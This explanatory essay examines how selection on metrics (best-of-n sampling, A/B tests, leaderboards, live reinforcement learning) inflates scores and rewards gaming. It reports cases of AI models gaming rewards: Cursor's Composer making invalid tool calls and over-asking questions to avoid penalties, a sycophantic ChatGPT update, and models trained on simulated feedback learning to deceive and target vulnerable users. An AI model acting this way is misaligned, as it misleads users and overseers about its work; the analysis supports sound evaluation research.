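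The most detailed measurements of this kind of selection come from best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so rescoring an answer does not expose the reward model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as $n$ grows. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its preferences served to train smaller reward models, which then picked the answers. As $n$ increased, the larger model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The curve followed

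$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were four times $\beta$, the peak would come at about 150 answers, and a third of the gain would be gone by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully at up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

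Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Under the variance-share rule, which Gao and colleagues also derive, true quality should keep rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the reward model learned from, but no better beyond it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, which is compatible with that explanation.

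In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) later studied how to stop before the decline. They call the problem a winner's curse, but in the terms used here it is gaming, because a fresh score from the same reward model would not reduce it. They prove that under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ increases, so a developer who has true scores for a sample of answers can calculate the best $n$.

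A softer rule picks high-scoring answers more often but does not always pick the top one. In one simulation, the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a well-tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer.

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is a good method, even with the right $n$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that it can be suboptimal for average true reward, and proposes a version that penalizes answers the model would rarely write. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. Both papers agree that too large an $n$ leads to reward hacking, and Sriraman and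 Block offer a variant whose performance does not fall as $n$ grows. The papers reach different conclusions because they measure success differently. A win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one as the same loss, so average reward is the safer measure where a single bad answer can do serious harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of selection to the amount of data about the goal. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between answers, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

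$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)},$$

where $K$ here stands for the strength of the selection, equal to $d^2$ in the earlier formula. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller models chose among up to 8,192 answers. With error-free comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. A fit on the plain logarithm of $M$ was almost as good, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

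By analogy, a team should match the number of candidates and rounds to how much it knows about the goal. More traffic on the same metric can't replace that knowledge. The analogy is loose because choosing among 20 agents selects much less strongly than choosing among thousands of answers, at least in a single round.

These experiments also leave out mistakes in human judgment, because they use a larger reward model's scores as the standard for a good answer. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. Their example is a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

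## What tournament economics predicts

The people who build a support agent, unlike the agent itself, often gain from a high score, because a successful launch can bring a promotion or a contract. Economists study such situations as rank-order tournaments, in which rewards depend only on the order of finish. The organizer fixes the prizes in advance, so winning by a tenth of a point earns the same prize as winning by ten points. A company that keeps its top-scoring agent and drops the others runs such a tournament among the builders.

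### Effort, luck and the prize

The standard model comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Two workers compete, and each one's output is the sum of effort $\mu$ and luck. The employer sees the output but can't tell how much of it was luck. The winner receives $W_1$ and the loser $W_2$. The cost of effort, $C(\mu)$, rises faster the harder someone works.

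Each worker adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which is the prize gap times the increase in the chance of winning. If the workers are equally able, both choose the effort at which

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1-W_2)\,g(0).$$

$C'(\mu)$ is the cost of one more unit of effort, and $g(0)$ is the density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck. The higher $g(0)$ is, the more often luck would leave the workers almost tied, so that a little more effort changes the result. If each worker's luck is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $g(0)$ is about $0.28/\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore halves the reward for extra effort, and the employer must double the prize gap to get the same effort.

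Suppose two equally good vendors each run a support agent on 1,000 conversations, and the winner gets a contract worth $1 million. The standard error of each score is 1.45 points, so $g(0)$ is about 0.195. One more point of true resolution rate is worth about $195,000 to a vendor, and each vendor improves its agent until the next point would cost that much. With 4,000 conversations each, a point would be worth about $390,000, so a more precise test gives vendors a stronger reason to improve their agents.

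Lazear and Rosen show that a tournament can produce the same effort as paying workers for each unit of output, as long as the workers don't mind risk. The employer needs to know only who did better, which is often easier to find out than how much each person produced. But two equally able contestants make the same effort, so luck alone decides which of them wins.

### Risk, cheating and neglected work

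Contestants can also improve their chances without doing better work. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants cannot choose how risky their output is. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, drops this assumption and finds that contestants take a lot of risk and make little effort. In the equation above, $g(0)$ falls if both contestants take more risk. Extra effort then raises the chance of winning by less, so both can work less and still win half the time.

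A contestant who is behind has a more direct reason to gamble. If one vendor's agent is truly 3 points worse than the other's, it has about a 7% chance of winning when each agent is tested on 1,000 conversations. A change that adds random swings with a standard deviation of 4 points raises that chance to 25%, even though the agent is no better on average. A very bad result leaves the vendor no worse off than a narrow loss would.

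In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for this behavior among managers of 334 growth-oriented mutual funds, who compete for investors through yearly rankings. They report that funds that were behind at midyear raised their volatility more in the second half than funds that were ahead. Contestants who dislike risk may do the opposite, and Lazear and Rosen expect them to be too cautious. For example, an engineer who would be blamed for a failed launch may avoid bold changes even when the top score wins a bonus.

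Cheating raises a contestant's score, as effort does, so a larger prize gap encourages both. In *Cheating in Contests*, Gilpatric (2011) studies contestants who weigh this advantage against the risk of being caught. If two equally able contestants cheat to the same extent, neither gains an advantage, but the organizer receives inflated scores.

With two contestants, only the difference between their scores matters, so taking a point from a rival helps as much as gaining one. Sabotage helps less with 20 contestants, because hurting one rival still leaves 18 others to beat. Random assignment of customers makes sabotage difficult in an A/B test. It is easier on public leaderboards, where people can vote against a rival's model.

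Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain why rewarding measured work can harm unmeasured work. When a person divides limited effort among several tasks, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the rest, so it is sometimes better not to reward the measured task strongly. A support team that competes on resolution rate has little reason to spend time on clear handover notes for human staff, because the notes don't count toward the metric.

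*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models a similar choice for AI developers. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is its average chance of beating each rival, minus the cost of the investment, and each capability $k$ counts with a weight $w_k$. Improving a capability with zero weight costs money but does not itself raise the chance of winning, so a developer invests in it only if the work also improves a capability that counts.

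### Who competes

Tournament economics predicts that people try harder for a bigger prize and sometimes sabotage rivals to win. These predictions apply to the engineers, vendors and AI developers who produce agent configurations, not to the configurations themselves. An automatic optimizer has no career or contract at stake, but its search rule can have some of the same effects because the optimizer bases new candidates on those that scored well.

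One producer can enter several configurations, and often only its best result counts. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the incentive this creates on leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. The paper compares each extra copy of a model to a lottery ticket, since it gets its own random draw of votes. If ten producers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it owns five of the 14 entries and has a 36% chance.

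A copy also changes the set of opponents that every other model faces, which can help or hurt the copy's producer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are enough votes. Copying a model therefore helps its producer if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, but makes almost no difference if the model has no realistic chance. Likewise, inside a company, a team that submits five rewordings of a prompt has an advantage over a team that submits one.

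Competition may also make luck more important over time by bringing the top models closer in true quality, so that more of the winner's lead comes from luck. Raman and colleagues show that if each further improvement is harder than the last, developers who are behind can catch up and the top of the ranking becomes crowded. Data from a public leaderboard and a model marketplace fit this prediction. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, though they kept some of their strengths.

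### A riskier agent among twenty

Even if nobody wants to gamble, choosing the top score favors variants with unpredictable results. Suppose that 19 of the 20 support agents are cautious edits of the current one. Their true resolution rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the running example. The last agent is riskier and 1 point worse on average, in one of two ways:

- A bold agent uses a new model that nobody has tried on this job. Its true rate could be anything around 69%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.
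- An erratic agent has a true rate of exactly 69%, but it depends on an outside service that is fast in some weeks and slow in others. This moves its score up or down by about 3 points for the whole test.

Each agent gets 1,000 conversations. The bold and erratic agents have the same distribution of scores, so each has the same chance of winning.

| Agent | Chance of winning | Average score if it wins | Average true rate if it wins |
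|---|---|---|---|
| Each cautious agent | 4.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Bold agent | 11% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Erratic agent | 11% | 74.5% | 69.0% |

The riskier agent wins more than twice as often as any one of the others, despite its lower average. Against a single cautious agent, it would win only about 40% of the time. It has the advantage in the larger field because beating 19 rivals, unlike beating one, requires an exceptional score, which the riskier agent produces more often.

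Whether this is a problem depends on where the risk comes from. When the bold agent wins, it is usually because the new model turned out to be good. Including it raises the chosen agent's average true lead over 70% from 1.1 to 1.3 points, so a company should welcome a few such candidates. The erratic agent wins only when the test falls in a good week, and including it lowers the average true lead to 0.8 points. If ten of the 20 agents were erratic, one of them would win about 73% of the time.

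The two kinds of agent look the same in a single test. The usual standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because all the conversations depend on the same service in the same week. Rerunning the winner in another week would distinguish them, because the bold agent would keep most of its lead, while the erratic one would fall back to about 69%.

In an automatic loop, the next candidates are edits of the winner, so they may depend on the same unreliable service. The loop then accumulates erratic agents even though no one chose to take a risk.

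### Why promoted workers disappoint

In a satirical 1969 book, Peter and Hull proposed the Peter Principle, which is that organizations promote people until they reach a job they can't do well. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, argues that promoted workers would disappoint even if the firm made every decision correctly. Workers who meet the standard for promotion have had good luck on average, and that luck doesn't last. As an extreme case, Lazear describes a firm that promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. Seven out of eight of those promoted will fail to do it again. He notes that this effect is closely related to the winner's curse.

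A firm that accounts for luck in observed results sets a higher cutoff for promotion. In Lazear's example, a worker belongs in the harder job if their lasting ability is at least 2, on a scale where ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, only half of an observed result then reflects lasting ability, so the firm should promote at about 4. If luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the cutoff is just above 2.

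The same reasoning gives a launch rule for agents. In the earlier example, switching to the more expensive model was worthwhile only if its true lead was at least 2 points. With 1,000 conversations per agent, about a third of a measured lead is real, so the company should require a measured lead of about 6.2 points. Winners that meet this threshold will still do worse after launch than in the test, but on average they will be good enough to justify the cost.

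Lazear shows that the firm should lower the bar for promotion, rather than raise it, if most candidates are suited to the harder job, because low results are partly bad luck.

The firm can also observe people for longer before deciding, but then good candidates spend more time in the wrong job. In one calculation with equal amounts of ability and luck, deciding after one period gives an average output of 3.000 over three periods. Waiting for a second period, which is assumed to reveal ability perfectly, gives 3.004. The benefit of waiting is tiny here but grows when luck matters more.

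Winners of tournaments also disappoint because people work less once the prize is decided. Lazear points out that remeasuring the losers can separate this explanation from luck, since they should improve if luck caused the winners' drop and get worse if reduced effort did. The effort explanation doesn't apply to a configuration itself, but a vendor that has won a contract might switch to a cheaper model or stop fixing faults. A company that suspects this can retest the losing vendors' agents too.

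### Good sellers who manage badly

Promotion can also fail because the new job differs from the one in which performance was measured. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. The data came from a company whose software tracks sales and calculates commissions. The researchers judged each manager by how individual subordinates' sales changed when they moved to or from that manager, so that managers didn't get credit for being assigned a strong team.

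Firms promoted their best salespeople. Doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by 32%. But among those promoted, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales under the new manager.

This comparison could mislead, because a weak seller who gets promoted probably has some other visible strength. Benson and colleagues therefore also compared people who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many others that month. Among these borderline managers, those from the top third of sellers did worst and those from the bottom third did best (p = 0.004 for a difference among the three groups). The researchers estimated that promoting the person on each team with the best predicted management skills would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

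These firms would have had better managers if they had promoted people who sold less. Luck cannot explain this, because in Lazear's account the best seller does worse after promotion but is still the best candidate on average. Measuring sales more accurately would not have helped, since the firms were selecting on the wrong quality.

The firms' policy may still have been sensible, because the prospect of promotion motivates the whole sales force. Benson and colleagues treat the 30% as what the firms gave up for that motivation, and do not claim that sales would rise by that much if the firms changed their rule. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave less weight to sales when promoting.

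This defense doesn't apply to agent configurations, because they don't lose motivation when a lower-scoring one is chosen. A company that tests agents on simple questions and then has the winner handle refunds and complaints should instead choose the agent that handles those harder tasks best. It may still have to reward its engineers or vendors for good results, but it can do that without deploying the top scorer.

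A better predictor may also be easier to game. Sellers who had shared more of their deals with colleagues seemed to make better managers, although the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence on sales. Collaboration is easier to fake than sales revenue. Benson and colleagues note that if firms promoted people for collaborating, workers could add colleagues to a sale in name only.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

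Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models in a tournament with commercial stakes. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce chess-style ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants and published only the best. Meta tested the 27 Llama 4 variants mentioned earlier, and Google tested ten variants between January and March 2025. The researchers found no such variants from academic labs. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

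To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the copies is about what chance would produce, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. The 38-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so it probably includes some real difference.

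Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing more variants, but report the result inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while a later passage gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

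Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure of 11 points. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. An 11-point gain is worth three or four places near the top of the ranking, though LMArena calls the effect minimal. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

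The dispute is partly about what counts as an unfair gain. The operator's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point about the released model. If 20 variants produced a 50-point gain, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 27 points and luck would account for only about a twentieth of the variance, so voters really would prefer the chosen model.

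The ranking would still be a poor guide to which company generally builds better models. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants. More votes would not remove that advantage. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

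Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants before a release and see the results privately (Arena, 2026). The released model's score counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes correct for luck in the private tests, but companies that test more variants keep their other advantages.

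Hays and colleagues suggest a rule that removes most of the benefit of entering copies. Each company ranks its own models, and if the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. If a company ranks copy A above copy B, but A scores 1,052 and B scores 1,069, both receive 1,052. The company's best final score cannot exceed the score of the model it ranked first, so it no longer gains from an extra copy that happens to get a lucky score. An employer could use the same rule when one team submits several agent variants.

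None of these rules prevents a company from building a model to please the voters. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that the Llama 4 model Meta entered was customized for human preference. The operator said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard separately. As with OpenAI's flattering update, fresh votes would probably not have exposed the problem.

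Private testing can also help a company learn what the voters like. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, they collected 19.4% of the leaderboard's prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, they replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with data from the leaderboard. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

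## Agents selected on users' reactions

Companies that run AI assistants can collect far more feedback than a public leaderboard, because their users constantly react to answers by pressing thumbs-up, deleting an edit, or coming back the next morning. Several companies use these reactions both to train new versions of an assistant and to choose among them, so a flaw in the metric can affect both steps.

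### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. None of its tests before the launch measured flattery. The rollout finished on a Friday, and OpenAI patched the model's instructions on Sunday night and began fully withdrawing the update on Monday.

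Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose this version. Engineers created many candidates and narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that, in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The company launched HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

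OpenAI's account is the better source on the training and the reasons for the launch, which OpenAI admits was a mistake. OpenAI doesn't give the number of candidates, and it mentions "usage patterns" without saying that HH won on daily return. Those details come from the newspaper's sources, some of them anonymous. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing, while three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

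Neither account gives the size of HH's lead or the number of users in the test, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the lead was luck. But luck doesn't explain the failure well, because it would have given an ordinary model an inflated score, whereas HH had a specific fault that users reward with their approval.

Other reporting on the same model family also points to gaming. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on the Arena leaderboard. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a "wow" bump, much larger than a merely statistically significant one. Some of that appeal was probably a real benefit. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o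 with the less agreeable GPT-5, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

Most of HH's flattery probably came from training. Choosing the best of five candidates can raise any one trait by at most about 1.2 times its standard deviation among them, and by less if the score also depends on other things. But HH beat its rivals in the A/B test, which gave the company a reason to overrule its own testers.

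Public complaints exposed the problem within days. OpenAI then went back to GG, the version from March, although its chief executive Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against GG could measure how HH differed from it, but not how far both had moved from earlier versions.

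In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help if users tire of flattery. However, HH had also done well on daily return, a slower measure than a thumbs-up, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came to serious harm while using ChatGPT for hours every day.

### Whether A/B testing is itself optimization

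A company that launches an update only when it raises the rate at which users return each day is optimizing for that rate, even if no engineer intended this. An update meant to fix one fault often changes a language model's behavior elsewhere, and any side effect that brings users back helps the update pass. Flattering users, hiding uncertainty or ending every answer with another question may be easier ways to bring users back than giving better answers.

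A/B tests can strengthen a single trait such as flattery, which needs only a steady push in one direction, despite the usual objection that they are very weak optimizers. A decision to launch or not conveys at most one bit of information, and picking one of eight candidates conveys at most three, whereas training can use millions of ratings to adjust billions of weights. A/B tests therefore can't shape a model as finely as training can.

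A rough calculation shows how strong that push could be. Suppose that each update changes the amount of flattery at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose also that this change has a correlation of 0.3 with the update's measured effect on daily return. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations above the middle, so if the company launches every update with a positive result, each launch adds

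$$0.80 \times 0.3 \approx 0.24 \text{ units}$$

of flattery on average. After 50 tests and about 25 launches, flattery has risen by about 6 units. That is hardly more than chance could do, since 25 launches chosen by coin toss would typically move it by about 5 units up or down. After 200 tests, selection adds about 24 units and chance only about 10.

The reply is reasonable for a company that makes a few dozen decisions, but weaker for one that tests hundreds of changes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it also tested many minor adjustments separately before combining them. The reply fails when the candidates come from training on the same reactions, because the company then only has to approve, in the A/B test, what training has already found.

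### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has gone furthest in this direction. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it trains its coding model, Composer, on live use:

1. Cursor serves the current version, or checkpoint, to users and records how they respond.
2. It turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these sessions into reward signals and updates the model's weights.
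3. It runs the new checkpoint on offline tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If there is no significant regression, it deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so there can be several new checkpoints a day. The offline tests and A/B tests involve selection, but training shapes the agent more than selection does. This training supplements Composer's main training, which took place in simulated coding sessions for the next model, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

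In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give intervals, sample sizes or starting rates, or say how many checkpoints they compared. If users normally keep 70% of edits and the gain is relative, a test with 80% power would need about 13,000 independent edits per version to detect it. Detecting the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups from a starting rate of 10% would take about 144,000 messages per version. Cursor probably has enough traffic for both, so luck need not explain much of the gains, but readers can't check. Faster responses may also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

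The two reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues report are clearly gaming, because they would have earned reward again on fresh data from the same system. In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of its tasks are hard. Its success rate is 60%. If it makes an invalid call on every hard task, it fails them all and they disappear from the data. The recorded rate rises to 90% while the real one falls to 45%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

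In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but the reward never penalized asking too much, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

A retained-edit rate has the same weakness. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 85%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 76 of the 100 edits. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the rate rises from 76% to 85%, but users keep only 68 edits. The published gain of 2.28% would be more convincing if it were reported with the number of edits per request.

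### Whether real users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to sustain, because users trying to get work done notice that something is wrong. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but both of Cursor's hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Monitoring revealed one of them, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the other.

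Meta's experience with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger gives the claim some support. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model built to increase engagement. After the public launch, Meta compared each of eight new versions with the previous one for a week. Seven raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of how much active users chatted. Luck has probably inflated the 19.4% figure, since it is the highest of several.

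Version 12 was the exception. The reward model built from user traffic, one of those used in training, scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. The reward model built from internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Among live users, the share of people engaging hardly changed, and the amount of chatting fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

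An earlier experiment at Meta had the opposite result. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They ran three versions on live traffic, with a million prompts each:

| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | 95% interval | Responses containing "bye" |
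|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | +0.7% to +18.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | +18.7% to +37.4% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version had learned to say goodbye affectionately in the middle of conversations, because users often leave a heart on a closing message. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. It still received the most hearts, so a team selecting on hearts would have chosen it. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations.

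Luck can't explain a gain of 28% with that interval, although the interval is somewhat too narrow if the same people wrote many of the prompts. The goodbyes alone can't explain it either. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so two extra goodbyes per hundred responses would add only about 2% to the rate. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone. Some users may value that, but the drop in helpfulness suggests that it made the responses less useful.

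These cases suggest that Cursor's claim holds when a reward model is wrong about what users like, as with version 12, because live users' reactions reveal the error. Those reactions don't reveal when a metric rewards what users like at the expense of what helps them. Programmers are better placed to notice such harm than people seeking companionship, because broken code soon fails. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a security flaw that surfaces months later would not count against it.

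Even discerning users can make a better model score worse by giving it harder requests. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines two models that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model also writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages users to trust it with difficult requests next time. Over two rounds, it succeeds on about 81% of its requests, compared with 87% for the old model, so it loses the A/B test although it is at least as good on both types of request. A model could likewise raise its score by steering users towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate for each type alongside the overall result.

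### Luck and flattery in a mental-health chatbot

A later case shows both problems in one product. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe eight rounds of changes to the instructions of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In each round, a group of AI agents analyzed recent conversations and wrote new instructions, which clinicians reviewed. One to three candidates then ran against the incumbent for about 48 hours. The company promoted the candidate that most increased next-day return, provided it passed automatic checks for safety violations and sycophancy.

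Seven rounds produced a winner, and the winners' measured gains compound to a total gain of 29.4%. Only two of these gains were convincing on their own. After shrinking each one towards the average of all 19 candidates, Zhu and colleagues estimate a true gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. If this correction is right, more than half of the measured gain was luck.

The interval is too narrow, as Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it treats the average candidate's gain of 1.02% as known. The reported errors imply that this average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and including that uncertainty would widen the interval to roughly 1% to 27%. Slingshot has no holdout group to check the estimate against, because its policy is not to keep users on instructions it believes are worse. Next-day return across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period,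 but there was no control group for comparison.

In the fourth round, a candidate that made Ash's answers shorter had an acceptable result on next-day return. But the company barred it because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the incumbent, a difference that shrinkage could not have revealed.

But selection on return doesn't always favor flattery. One of the two convincing gains came from a change called "Honest over agreeable", which had a measured gain of 5.1%, or 2.6% after correction.

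Slingshot's actual goal is better mental health, which changes too slowly to measure in a two-day test. Zhu and colleagues defend next-day return by citing a study in which heavier users of Ash had larger improvements in depression scores. People who are getting better may also be more willing to keep using the app, so the study doesn't prove that raising return improves health.

Users can return more often without spending more time in the app. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a deployment with about 4,400 users in each group, in which next-day return rose by 2.15 percentage points (p = 0.012). Sessions became 19% shorter, and total active time did not change. Users expressed more appreciation and disagreed less, but how often they gained insight did not clearly change (p = 0.40). These results suggest that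 the chatbot was not simply prolonging conversations. They don't rule out flattery, which would also make users more appreciative and less inclined to disagree.

### Experiments with simulated audiences

Simulations can measure the harm directly, which live tests seldom do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

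El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. All the figures are increases:

| Audience | Success | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% in vote share | 22.3% in disinformation, 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
| Social media users | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation, 16.3% in promotion of harmful behavior |

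These harms appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A large percentage increase can be small in absolute terms if the behavior was rare at first, as may be the case for disinformation on social media.

Both studies show that optimizing for approval can produce deception that no one asked for, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real products. A simulated buyer may be easier to fool than a real one, and it can't discover later that the product doesn't work. Both studies also trained their models on the audience's reactions, which is closer to Cursor's method than to choosing among 20 finished agents.

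### Reading conversations before a launch

People who read the conversations or tried the models noticed the flattery in HH and the goodbyes in Meta's model, while the metric rewarded both. Such qualitative review can catch faults that nobody thought to measure, but it is subjective. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt that an update was off when nothing was wrong, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the warning about HH looked at the time.

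Reviewers can easily miss faults that affect few users. If a model manipulates 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Rarer problems need much larger samples. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including none of them. It makes sense to sample heavy users more often, because in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show whether heavy use caused those outcomes.

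Once a reviewer has identified a fault, a team can write an automatic check for it. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process after withdrawing HH. Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes extra rewards used to discourage habits that staff noticed during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

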